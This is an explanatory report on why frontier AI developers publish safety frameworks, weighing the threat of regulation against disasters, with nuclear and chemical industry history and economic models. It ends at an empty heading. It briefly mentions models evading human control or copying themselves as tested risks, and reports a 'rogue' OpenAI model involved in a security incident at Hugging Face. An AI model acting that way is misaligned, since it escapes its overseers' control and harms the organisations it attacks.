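# The threat of binding rules on frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026, and the strength of their safety frameworks

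## AI safety frameworks and the claim that self-regulation needs a disaster

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable model whose abilities could be dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They called industry self-regulation an important first step but doubted that it would be enough without government involvement.

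Since September 2023, many frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how a company tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. No AI law required the first frameworks, which raises the question of why companies wrote them and what determines how strict they are. An old explanation, drawn from other dangerous industries, is that companies regulate themselves properly only after a disaster. A competing explanation is that they do so because they expect the government to step in.

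### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was the first framework. It sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's own models were at level 2 at the time. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what that person could do with search engines and textbooks. By a catastrophe Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

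To check whether a model had reached that point, Anthropic promised to test it every time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better training methods. The company designed the tests to trigger about a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous, so that it could not become dangerous between tests.

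If a model triggered one of the tests, Anthropic had to stop training it until security was good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would probably fail to steal it. The company also could not let anyone use the model until world-class experts had tried hard to get serious help with mass-casualty weapons from it and failed.

Anthropic had two ways out: it could conclude that a test had been too cautious, write new tests and carry on, or its board could amend the whole policy. Anthropic has amended the policy repeatedly, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.1.

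Other companies' frameworks follow the same outline with varying firmness. The research organisation METR, which first proposed such policies, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards on how the company releases a model, but only eight set conditions for halting a model's development. There is some evidence that the commitments affect behaviour. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put stronger protections on new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. However, each company still sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and interprets the results.

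### Pledges, laws and enforcement

Anthropic's 2023 framework was a voluntary pledge. If the company had broken it, staff might have resigned and journalists might have written about it, but no AI safety law allowed any authority to fine the company. Companies can easily fail to keep such pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR could find only twelve frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

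An enforced law differs in that an authority checks what the company does and can penalise it. An intermediate case is a law that has passed but is not yet enforced, because the duties start later, or because the regulator cannot yet fine anyone or has never used its power to do so. A company may well change its behaviour at this stage, since it knows roughly what will be required. It may even do so while a bill is still being debated, if it thinks the bill has a good chance of passing.

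A safety framework that began as a voluntary commitment can become a legal requirement. California's SB 53 provides that a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. Three US states have now enacted statutes on safety frameworks, according to the policy group ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. These statutes make self-regulation harder to identify, because where the law requires a framework, only what a company promises beyond the legal minimum is still voluntary.

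### The disaster explanation and Three Mile Island

The disaster explanation holds that effective self-regulation arises only after a serious accident. Many historical cases support a similar claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, notes that American drug makers did not need approval to sell a medicine until after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people in 1937. That case concerns law, though, and the standard example of an industry that policed itself is American nuclear power.

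On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, who had no training for the situation, misread what was happening. Walker (2004) recounts in *Three Mile Island* that the chief executives of the nuclear utilities formed a joint committee within two weeks, and that the committee soon created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO opened in January 1980 with $11 million a year from the utilities and plans for a staff of two hundred.

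INPO inspects nuclear plants and grades them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, described how this worked around 2010. Every two years a team of about twenty people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the 26 utility chiefs and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also charged well-graded plants less and required its members to belong to INPO or show equally good oversight.

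INPO seems to have worked. Emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' radiation exposure all fell markedly from the mid-1980s. But INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the government tightened its own rules in the same years.

The best-known scholarly account is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. It draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe a nuclear industry whose safety practices were appalling until the Three Mile Island accident prompted it to act. Before the accident, utilities had acted more independently. Afterwards, they were hostages of each other because each understood that a meltdown at the worst-run plant in the country could force the best-run one to close, which gave every company a stake in the others' competence. The oil-spill commission also concluded that "it took a crisis" to transform the industry's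 safety culture.

### The regulator was there too

But the accident also made the industry fear what Washington would do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. In October 1979 it fined the plant's operator a record $155,000, which would have been $725,000 without a legal cap. The NRC imposed new requirements on instruments, radiation monitoring and plant supervision, and moved to put full-time inspectors at every operating plant. On a presidential commission, a proposal to ask for a moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority. When that commission reported, the nuclear safety committees of the Senate and the House held their first joint hearing, according to the U.S. Congress transcript.

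According to Walker, utility leaders wanted better management partly to improve safety and partly to limit the NRC's role. They said openly that they hoped to reduce the "intrusion of government and prescriptive regulation into our management."

The order of events is only weak evidence that the disaster mattered more than the threat of regulation. The executives formed their committee before the fine and before the presidential commission had reported, but they came to fear the government at almost the same time as they came to fear another accident. President Carter announced the commission on 5 April, eight days after the accident, and utility executives did not need to see a fine that week to guess that regulation was coming.

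INPO's later history suggests that it relied on the regulator's power. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators were sleeping on shift. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. In 1987 the NRC, the federal regulator, shut the plant down. INPO then convened an industry panel that condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil-spill commission rightly treated this as the moment when INPO proved its influence, but it came after the NRC had closed the plant.

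Researchers who look to nuclear power for lessons about AI tend to credit both the meltdown and the threat of regulation for the industry's self-regulation. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), citing later work by Rees with Neil Gunningham, lists peer pressure, fragile public trust that all the companies shared, and "a perennial threat of regulatory action" as the conditions that let the industry regulate itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the nuclear case unusually effective self-regulation and describes federal regulators as an important check on it. This reading of the history is probably right, but it does not show whether the threat would have been enough without the meltdown.

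The usual second example, the chemical industry, also makes it hard to separate the effect of a disaster from the effect of a regulatory threat. The industry launched its safety programme, Responsible Care, in 1985, the year after a gas leak at Bhopal in India. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, the researcher Andrew King points out that after each accident every chemical company faced financial losses and the prospect of more regulation, whoever was at fault. Cases where self-regulation failed don't separate the two causes either. American electric utilities fended off regulation of toxic coal ash and relied on a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam gave way and released more than a billion gallons. The utilities had faced neither a serious threat of regulation nor a disaster that prompted their plan, so both theories would have predicted weak self-regulation.

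### The threat explanation

The rival theory is that companies police themselves when they expect costly binding rules, and do so more strictly as those rules look more likely, tougher or closer. On this view, disasters seem to be the cause of self-regulation because they usually bring the threat of such rules.

There is a decent economic reason to take this seriously. Safety costs money, and a company that spends on it alone risks losing out to cheaper rivals. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argued that firms therefore need outside pressure to make self-regulation pay, most obviously the threat of future government regulation. Buyers can also supply that pressure. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars, because it thought buyers would care. Arbel (2026),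 in *Catalytic Regulation*, uses that case, along with INPO, to argue that a safety culture can come before regulation. The Volvo case is convincing, but INPO is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that feared regulation would also act before the rules arrived.

### Why AI is a useful case

In AI, the two suspected causes of self-regulation, a disaster and the threat of binding rules, did not occur together, at least for a while. The first frameworks appeared in 2023 without any AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island. In March 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) still described a large-scale AI disaster as something to prevent, and in January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* expressed the hope that AI safety could improve without a catastrophe to force it. This counts against the claim that self-regulation needs a disaster, if the claim is taken literally. Its defenders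 can fairly reply that they meant *effective* self-regulation, and that a document on a company's website may not qualify. So it matters how strong the frameworks are and whether they got stronger.

The threat of regulation, meanwhile, varied considerably. In April 2026, Arbel described a "regulatory drought" in Washington, where the federal government saw rules mainly as a handicap in the race with China. By July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was reporting that fears about cyberattacks had twice that summer pushed the same administration to improvise regulation of new models. A cause that varies like this is much easier to study than one that arrives once, on the same day as a meltdown.

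The case is imperfect. INPO is a shared body that inspects every company's plants, while a framework is one company's promise about itself, so evidence about frameworks is weak evidence of whether AI developers could build an INPO. The accident-free period may also be over. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the administration's change of course to Anthropic's disclosure on 7 April that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. That disclosure was a warning rather than an accident, but a later episode is harder to dismiss. After reports that a rogue OpenAI model had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other firms announced a voluntary safety alliance. The advocacy group Public Citizen replied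 in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that the incident should end any faith in voluntary initiatives.

The Three Mile Island accident transformed the nuclear industry even though its radiation had no measurable effect on public health, so an AI incident could count as a disaster even if nobody died. The clearer evidence therefore comes from 2023 to early 2026, when the likelihood of binding rules changed several times without a comparable accident. That period can be used to test whether developers' safety frameworks grew stronger as binding rules became more likely and weaker as the rules became less likely.

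## How the threat of a law changes what a company does voluntarily

A company that fears a costly law can lobby against it, wait to see whether it passes, or voluntarily do part of what it would require, in the hope that legislators will then leave the company alone. The threat explanation of self-regulation is based on this last response. Economists have modelled it since the 1990s, mostly for pollution, and have found that companies usually do more voluntarily when a law is more likely, with important exceptions.

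### One company and one possible law

*Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (Segerson, 1998) presents a food company's choice as a decision tree. The company can adopt a safety measure now or wait. If it waits, the government will impose the measure with some probability p. Contamination can happen with or without the measure, but the measure makes it less likely.

Let V be the company's expected profit if it volunteers, M its profit if the government forces the measure on it, and N its profit if it never adopts the measure. All three already allow for expected losses from contamination. The company should volunteer if

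V ≥ pM + (1 − p)N.

The right-hand side is what the company can expect if it does not volunteer and hopes the government does nothing. Segerson expected V to be at least as large as M, because a company that volunteers can meet the standard in the cheapest way and earns some public goodwill, while a mandate may require an expensive method and brings little goodwill. If a mandate is certain unless the company acts (p = 1), the company always does at least as well by volunteering. If there is no chance of a mandate (p = 0), it volunteers only if extra sales and lower damage payments cover the cost.

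A company does better to volunteer once a mandate becomes likely enough. Suppose it would earn 100 without the measure, 90 if it volunteered and 75 under a mandate. It should volunteer once the chance of a mandate reaches 40%. If a clumsier mandate left it with only 50, a 20% chance would be enough.

The threat of a law matters most where customers don't reward safety. Buyers can't tell how much pesticide residue is on their food, even after eating it for years, so a producer that reduces the residue sells no more than before. Lawsuits might make up for this, but victims often can't prove what harmed them, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Customers and lawsuits also seem to provide weak incentives to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Many of the victims would not be customers, and *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues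 that developers will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they could not pay for it.

In Segerson's model, the company has only two options, because its voluntary measure must match the one the government would impose. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model bargaining between a regulator and a polluter over how much to clean up, with legislation as the fallback if they fail to agree. They continued this work in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

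An example with invented numbers shows why the threat of a law affects what a polluter and a regulator will agree to. Suppose the law would require the polluter to cut 10 units, and the cost of a cut is its square, so the law would cost the polluter 100. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the polluter expects to pay 30 by holding out. It would therefore accept any certain cut up to about 5.5 units, which also costs 30. A regulator who cares only about the average cut would accept anything above 3 units, which is 30% of 10, so the two can agree on a cut between 3 and 5.5 units. If the law has an 80% chance of passing, the range rises to between 8 and 8.9 units.

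Segerson and Miceli found that there is always a deal between a regulator and a single company that benefits both. A more likely law generally leads to a larger cut in pollution, and if the law is likely enough, the deal may produce the cut that is best for society. When the law is unlikely, the regulator may accept a very small cut.

### A toy example

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that act first and on their own. This is closer to the AI case than a formal bargain with a regulator, because most safety frameworks did not come out of one. In the model, people who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. If companies already do enough, the campaign is no longer worth the effort.

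The following toy example applies that idea to a frontier developer. The numbers are invented, and only the directions matter.

The company chooses the strength of its framework, s, on a scale from 0 (no commitments) to 10. A framework of strength s costs it s², so each further commitment costs more than the last. A binding law would cost it 100. The law has a probability p of passing if the company does nothing, and each point of strength removes a tenth of that probability. The company's total expected cost is

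s² + 100p(1 − s/10).

At strength s, strengthening the framework slightly costs 2s per point and saves 10p per point in expected legal costs. The company should strengthen its framework until the two are equal, at s = 5p. If p is 0.6, the best strength is 3. The framework then costs 9 and lowers the chance of the law from 60% to 42%, so the total expected cost is 51, compared with 60 with no framework. If p falls to 0.1, the best strength falls to 0.5.

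The framework is worthwhile for the company only because it makes the law less likely. If legislators ignored the framework, the second term would be 100p whatever the company did, and the best strength would be 0. A company therefore has the strongest possible reason to volunteer when a law is certain unless companies act. If the law is certain whatever they do, a company has reason to prepare for its requirements, but no reason to go beyond them.

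Companies can also lobby to lower p. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the law's probability as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. Suppose the company in the toy example can cut p from 0.6 to 0.4 by spending 5 on lobbying. Its best framework then has strength 2, and its total expected cost, including the lobbying, is 41 instead of 51. The company will therefore lobby and still publish a framework, but a weaker one than it would have published without lobbying.

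### How a weak pledge can stop a law

In the toy example, a more likely law always leads to a stronger framework. This is close to the usual view. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) cites several scholars who hold that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat. But the toy example's result depends on assuming that any increase in the framework's strength makes the law slightly less likely. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell 2004) makes a different assumption and reaches a more surprising result.

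In their model a law would require an industry to clean up by 0.5 units, and cleaning up by z units costs z². An environmental group wants as much cleaning up as possible, but it must pay a cost k to campaign for the law, which then passes with probability p. If the industry has already cleaned up by V, the group's expected gain from campaigning is p(0.5 − V), and it stays at home if this is no more than k. So the industry can stop the campaign by cleaning up by exactly

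V = 0.5 − k/p.

Doing less than this is a waste of money, because the group campaigns anyway. Doing more is also a waste.

Let k be 0.05. If the law has a 15% chance of passing, the industry needs to clean up by only 0.17 units, a third of what the law would require, and it does so voluntarily. If the law has a 50% chance, the industry would need to clean up by 0.4 units, at a cost of 0.16. The law's expected cost is only 0.125, so the industry does nothing and risks the law passing. If the law has a 90% chance, the industry again cleans up voluntarily, by 0.44 units. As the law becomes more likely, voluntary action therefore rises, falls to zero, and then resumes at a higher level.

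The exact shape of this relationship shouldn't be taken too seriously, because real campaigns aren't all-or-nothing and companies don't know how determined their opponents are. Lyon and Maxwell found that uncertainty about opponents' determination can also push voluntary action up or down. Sometimes an industry does more than it needs to in case its opponents are unusually determined. Lyon and Maxwell offered this as a reason why companies sometimes act when a law looks remote. In the early 2000s, for example, 28 large companies in the Chicago Climate Exchange promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 4%, even though the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits.

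A pledge that stops a law may be much weaker than the law. The company only has to offer enough to persuade its opponents that fighting for the law isn't worthwhile, and that isn't much when the fight would be expensive and likely to fail. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that official voluntary programmes may be weak tools that governments use when opposition makes a tax impossible. If so, a voluntary programme is a sign that the threat of a tax was weak.

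### When a promise may become law

Companies have another reason to be cautious about voluntary commitments. Legislators who don't know what to require may write what the leading companies already do into the bill, and a company can't easily argue that a test is impossible if it has said publicly that it runs it. A strong voluntary framework may make a law less likely, but it may also make the law stricter if one passes.

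Suppose in the toy example that the law copies the company's framework, so that it costs 100 + 10s instead of 100. The total expected cost is now

s² + p(1 − s/10)(100 + 10s),

which simplifies to 100p + (1 − p)s². For any p below 1 this gets larger as s gets larger, so the best strength is 0. Take the company that previously chose a strength of 3 when p was 0.6. The framework still cuts the chance of the law to 42%, but the law would now cost 130. The expected cost is 63.6, compared with 60 for publishing nothing. The fear of codification has cancelled the whole incentive.

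The best strength is exactly zero because of the numbers in the example. If the law copied only half as much, so that each point of strength added 5 to its cost, the best strength would be about 2.1, lower than 3 but well above zero. More generally, a likely law can produce weak promises if companies expect legislators to copy them. This fear should also affect how companies write their frameworks, because it gives them a reason to promise "appropriate" precautions, which are not worth copying, instead of a numerical threshold that is easy to copy into a statute.

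A law such as California's SB 53, which requires each developer to follow its own framework, raises this worry more directly. A company's promises then bind it but not its competitors, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less.

Some companies may want legislators to write their voluntary commitments into law. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that businesses do not always want to prevent regulation, partly because it can raise their rivals' costs. A developer that already runs expensive tests loses little if the law requires everyone to run them. If it wants such a law, the chance of getting one is a reason to write a stronger framework, so the framework's strength is not evidence that the developer fears regulation.

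### The five parts of a threat

The toy example describes a law by its probability and its cost, or strictness. A real company also has to guess when the law would start to apply, whether anyone would enforce it, and whether a court or a higher legislature would override it. The table adds these doubts one at a time to the original example, which leaves out codification. The figures are again invented.

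| What the company expects | Expected cost of the law | Best framework strength |
|---|---|---|
| A law costing 100 has a 60% chance of passing | 60 | 3 |
| There is also only a 50% chance that anyone will enforce it | 30 | 1.5 |
| There is also a one-in-three chance that a higher authority will override it | 20 | 1 |
| It will also not start for two years, which makes its cost seem a fifth smaller | 16 | 0.8 |

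The bills in the first and last rows are equally likely to pass, but the last gives the company barely a quarter of the incentive that the first does. News coverage mostly follows how likely a bill is to pass, so readers can easily overestimate how much a company fears a popular bill with a distant start date and no regulator to enforce it.

The parts of a threat also affect one another. A stricter law would cost companies more, so they will fight it harder, and it may be less likely to pass. A long delay before a law takes effect gives companies time to get it repealed. Enforcement is easy to forget, partly because economists often assume it. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, for instance, any law that passes is enforced perfectly and at no cost.

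The risk of being overridden is especially important in the United States, where a federal law can displace state laws. Lawyers call this preemption, a word economists also use for a company's attempt to prevent a law, as in the title of Lyon and Maxwell's paper. Even if a state legislature is determined to regulate, a company may discount the threat because it expects Congress to override the state's law.

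The effect of a threat also depends on the government's reputation for carrying out its threats. Segerson warned that a government must be prepared to impose mandatory standards if the voluntary approach fails. Companies that have seen a government back down will presumably expect it to do so again.

### A weak law on the wrong company

A law's strictness depends partly on whom it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist, such as a hospital supplier, that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first decides how much to invest in the system's performance and in its safety. The specialist then adds its own investment, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either company or both.

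In an example with invented numbers, the developer brings safety up to 4 without any rule, and the specialist raises it to 6. The government then requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 5, which it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 5 regardless of how much the developer does, so it can stop at 3 and leave the rest to the specialist. The product ends up at 5, which is legal but less safe than before the rule.

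Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever costs are quadratic and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule can backfire only if the minimum it requires is at or below the level of safety the companies would have reached on their own. This can happen when the rule covers only the specialist or both companies, but never when it covers only the developer. They also found that well-chosen minimums for both companies can improve safety and make both better off, because each can then invest without worrying that the other will invest too little.

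This model covers laws in force, so it is only indirect evidence about threats. But a developer that expects the burden to fall on its customers has less reason to fear a law, and if the same logic applies in advance, it may start to cut back on safety before the law takes effect. The chance of a law that binds *developers* is therefore what matters for a developer's framework.

### Why companies leave it to each other

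The analysis so far applies to a single company, or to an industry that acts as one. But a law usually covers every company in an industry, so each benefits when another company's good behaviour prevents the law.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16, and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the companies don't make the cut voluntarily. Under the tax, each company would cut its emissions to 8 and keep $64. If they shared the cut voluntarily, each would keep $96.

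But the two companies won't share the cut. If one is going to cut anyway, the other does better by cutting nothing and keeping its full $100. The first company then has to make the whole cut for the industry to meet the target. That leaves it with $84, which is still more than the $64 it would have under the tax.

Voluntary cuts are less reliable when the target is stricter. If total emissions have to fall to 12, a company that makes the whole cut alone keeps $36, the same as it would under the tax. It then has no reason to make the other company's share of the cut, and both may do nothing. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

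Suppose the toy example has five identical developers, and the chance of a law depends on the average strength of their frameworks. Each developer bears the full cost of strengthening its own framework, but doing so raises the average by only a fifth as much. If p is 0.6, each company acting alone does best by choosing a strength of 0.6, although all five would be better off if they all chose 3.

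If legislators judge the industry by its worst company, as people judged nuclear power after Three Mile Island, then any framework strength between 0 and 3 is stable once all companies share it, because none gains by doing more than the weakest or by becoming the weakest. The industry could remain at either end of that range, and a body that inspects and compares its member companies could help to move it up.

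AI developers also risk losing customers and investors to less careful rivals. Thomas quotes Anthropic's explanation for dropping a safety guarantee on new models, which was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." This is the company's own, flattering account of its motives, but it fits the theoretical models. Companies could agree on a common standard and punish anyone who breaks it, but competition law often limits how far rivals can do this. Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervised industry body, partly to get around that limit.

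### Threats without disasters

Some industries have acted under threat without first having an accident like Three Mile Island. Dawson and Segerson report that threats of a carbon tax prompted voluntary agreements in the German energy sector, and that threats of a packaging tax did the same in Norway. These cases show that a threat can be enough to get companies to sign an agreement. It is harder to establish whether the companies then did more than they would have done anyway, and the existence of an agreement doesn't show that they did.

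Maxwell and colleagues tried to find out whether the threat of regulation changed what American factories did voluntarily. Nobody can observe how much a company fears regulation, so they used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in, reasoning that a campaign for new rules is more likely to succeed when these groups have more members. They found that where membership increased, companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals.

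This is probably the most direct support for the threat explanation outside AI, because it concerns what companies emitted and not just what they promised. But membership in conservation groups is a rough proxy for the threat of a law. Where people are joining these groups, customers, employees and neighbours also care more about pollution, and companies may have cut emissions in response to them rather than to the threat.

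Companies may also hope for favours from the regulator. Innes and Sam (2008) note that the US Environmental Protection Agency did not promise participants in one early voluntary programme any relief from normal enforcement, but later offered members of its Performance Track programme less frequent reporting and more flexible permits. A company that joins for these benefits is responding to rules that already exist, and a researcher could easily mistake this for fear of new ones.

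### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known case of disappointing self-regulation. It began in Canada, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version in October 1989. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that the leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only on industries that citizens and the government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe.

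The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than a hundred management practices, and all of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt it. But the codes mostly required companies to have certain procedures, and left them to set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices.

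Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a form signed by its chief executive, and nobody outside the companies had to check it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, had twice shown its assessments of nuclear plants to the federal regulator.

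King and Lenox compared companies in the programme with chemical companies outside it and found that members had not reduced their pollution any faster. They concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". Companies chose whether to belong, so the comparison can't show exactly what members would have done without the programme. Still, if the programme had transformed the chemical industry as INPO seems to have transformed nuclear power, some sign should have appeared.

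Bhopal was far deadlier than Three Mile Island but produced a much weaker programme, which counts against the disaster explanation. A disaster may well be necessary without being sufficient, but then something else has to explain why only some industries respond properly.

This is also a problem for the threat explanation, because the chemical industry feared regulation too. Its trade association had been founded partly to protect members from damaging government rules. The best explanation is that a threat encourages companies to do what legislators and the public can see. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike. If outsiders can't tell a company that follows the codes from one that has merely signed them, signing is enough to get the political benefit. In the toy example, the strength that legislators perceive is what makes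 the law less likely, and the company will do as little as it can to achieve it.

According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had since replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry had been getting cleaner overall, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a later piece by one of the two researchers, published by the Tuck School of Business, concludes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

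### Promises under pressure

A company that writes a strong framework because it fears a law may not follow the framework. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied this problem among American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had promised to monitor their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, but less likely to keep a promise made under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to follow through.

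The first two findings are compatible because inspecting a company often is different from demanding a promise from it. Frequent inspections make it harder to break a promise unnoticed. An explicit threat attracts promises from companies that want only to escape a penalty, and they have little reason to do more once they have escaped it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

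The facilities studied faced sanctions under an existing law rather than the possibility of a new one, so the finding may not carry over fully to AI. But it is a good reason to separate the strength of a framework's text from whether the company obeys it, since a serious threat of legislation could strengthen the text without improving compliance.

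## What the threat explanation predicts for AI safety frameworks

The threat explanation makes clearer predictions about how strong frameworks are than about whether companies follow them. The claim that the threat mattered and the disaster didn't can be interpreted in two ways, which lead to different conclusions about Three Mile Island but the same conclusion about AI.

### Mediator or confounder?

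On one reading, a disaster alarms the public, the government threatens the industry with new rules, and the industry polices itself to avoid them:

disaster → threat → self-regulation.

The threat is then a mediator, which *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* defines as a variable on the causal pathway between a cause and its outcome. The disaster is still a cause, because without it there would have been no threat. Three Mile Island fits this reading fairly well. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the oil-spill commission's chapter on industry safety, the presidential commission on the accident called for strict federal standards and for the industry to set and police standards of its own. The utilities created INPO two months later, though their executives had begun organising well before.

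On the other reading, the threat comes first, and no arrow runs from the disaster to self-regulation at all:

disaster ← threat → self-regulation.

The threat is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look causally linked when they aren't. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, points out that a common cause has to come before the supposed cause. The threat of chemical regulation doesn't cause gas leaks, but it can influence which accidents people remember as the start of a safety programme. If an industry already fears new rules and has begun to organise, a large accident gives historians an obvious date for the beginning of its programme. The same accident in an industry with nothing under way may leave no programme to explain. So "disaster" in this diagram means an accident that people later recorded as a founding disaster.

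Responsible Care, for example, had its origins before the Bhopal leak of December 1984, although its launch in 1985 makes it look like a response. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, report that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of policy in 1979 because it was worried about its credibility with the public and the government. In the early 1980s the Canadian government began to review its law on environmental contaminants, and the association hoped voluntary action would forestall restrictive rules. A dozen companies signed the statement in 1983. According to CIAC's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, the association's own account, 96% of its members had signed before the leak.

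The Bhopal leak led the association's board to meet immediately and make the commitment compulsory. But the leak can't be why the programme existed, because nearly all the members had already joined by then.

But the threat had its own causes. Moffet and colleagues trace the demands for stricter regulation to a series of accidents that began at a chemical factory in Seveso, Italy, in 1976. The threat was therefore a mediator for the earlier accidents and at least partly a confounder for Bhopal. VanderWeele shows how body weight can have both roles in a study of how exercise affects the heart. Weight is a confounder because a high body weight can make people exercise less and can also cause heart disease, and it is a mediator because exercise changes people's weight. VanderWeele's remedy is to use weight measured before the exercise. The equivalent here is to ask how serious the threat of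 regulation was before the accident.

An example with invented numbers shows why the timing matters. Suppose that half of 100 industries have had a disaster. The table shows how many in each group regulate themselves well.

| | High threat | Low threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 24 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 25 of 50 |
| No disaster | 6 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 10 of 50 |

Half of the industries that had a disaster regulate themselves well, compared with a fifth of the others. But among industries that face the same threat, a disaster makes no difference. With or without one, 60% regulate themselves well under a high threat and 10% do under a low threat.

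Either diagram could have produced these numbers. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) shows that mediation and confounding are statistically identical, so researchers can distinguish them only on conceptual grounds. But if the threat is a mediator, preventing the disasters would also have prevented most of the threats, and the share of well-run industries in the top row would have been 20% instead of 50%. If the threat is a confounder, preventing the disasters would have changed neither the threats nor the share.

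The distinction hardly matters for AI, because both diagrams have an arrow from the threat to self-regulation and neither has one directly from the disaster to self-regulation. Both therefore imply that an industry under a serious threat will regulate itself equally well whether or not it has had a disaster. In the table, 6 of the 10 industries that faced a serious threat without having had a disaster do well. If the disaster explanation were right, that number would be close to zero.

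Many defenders of the disaster explanation could reasonably accept a middle position, that a threatened industry would do something about safety without a disaster, but less than it would after one. A disaster may work directly, by frightening the people who run the plants, or indirectly, by making companies believe a threat they would otherwise have ignored. The AI case can show whether a threat is enough to produce strong frameworks, but not how much stronger they would have been after a disaster, or which diagram is right about nuclear power.

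### What to measure

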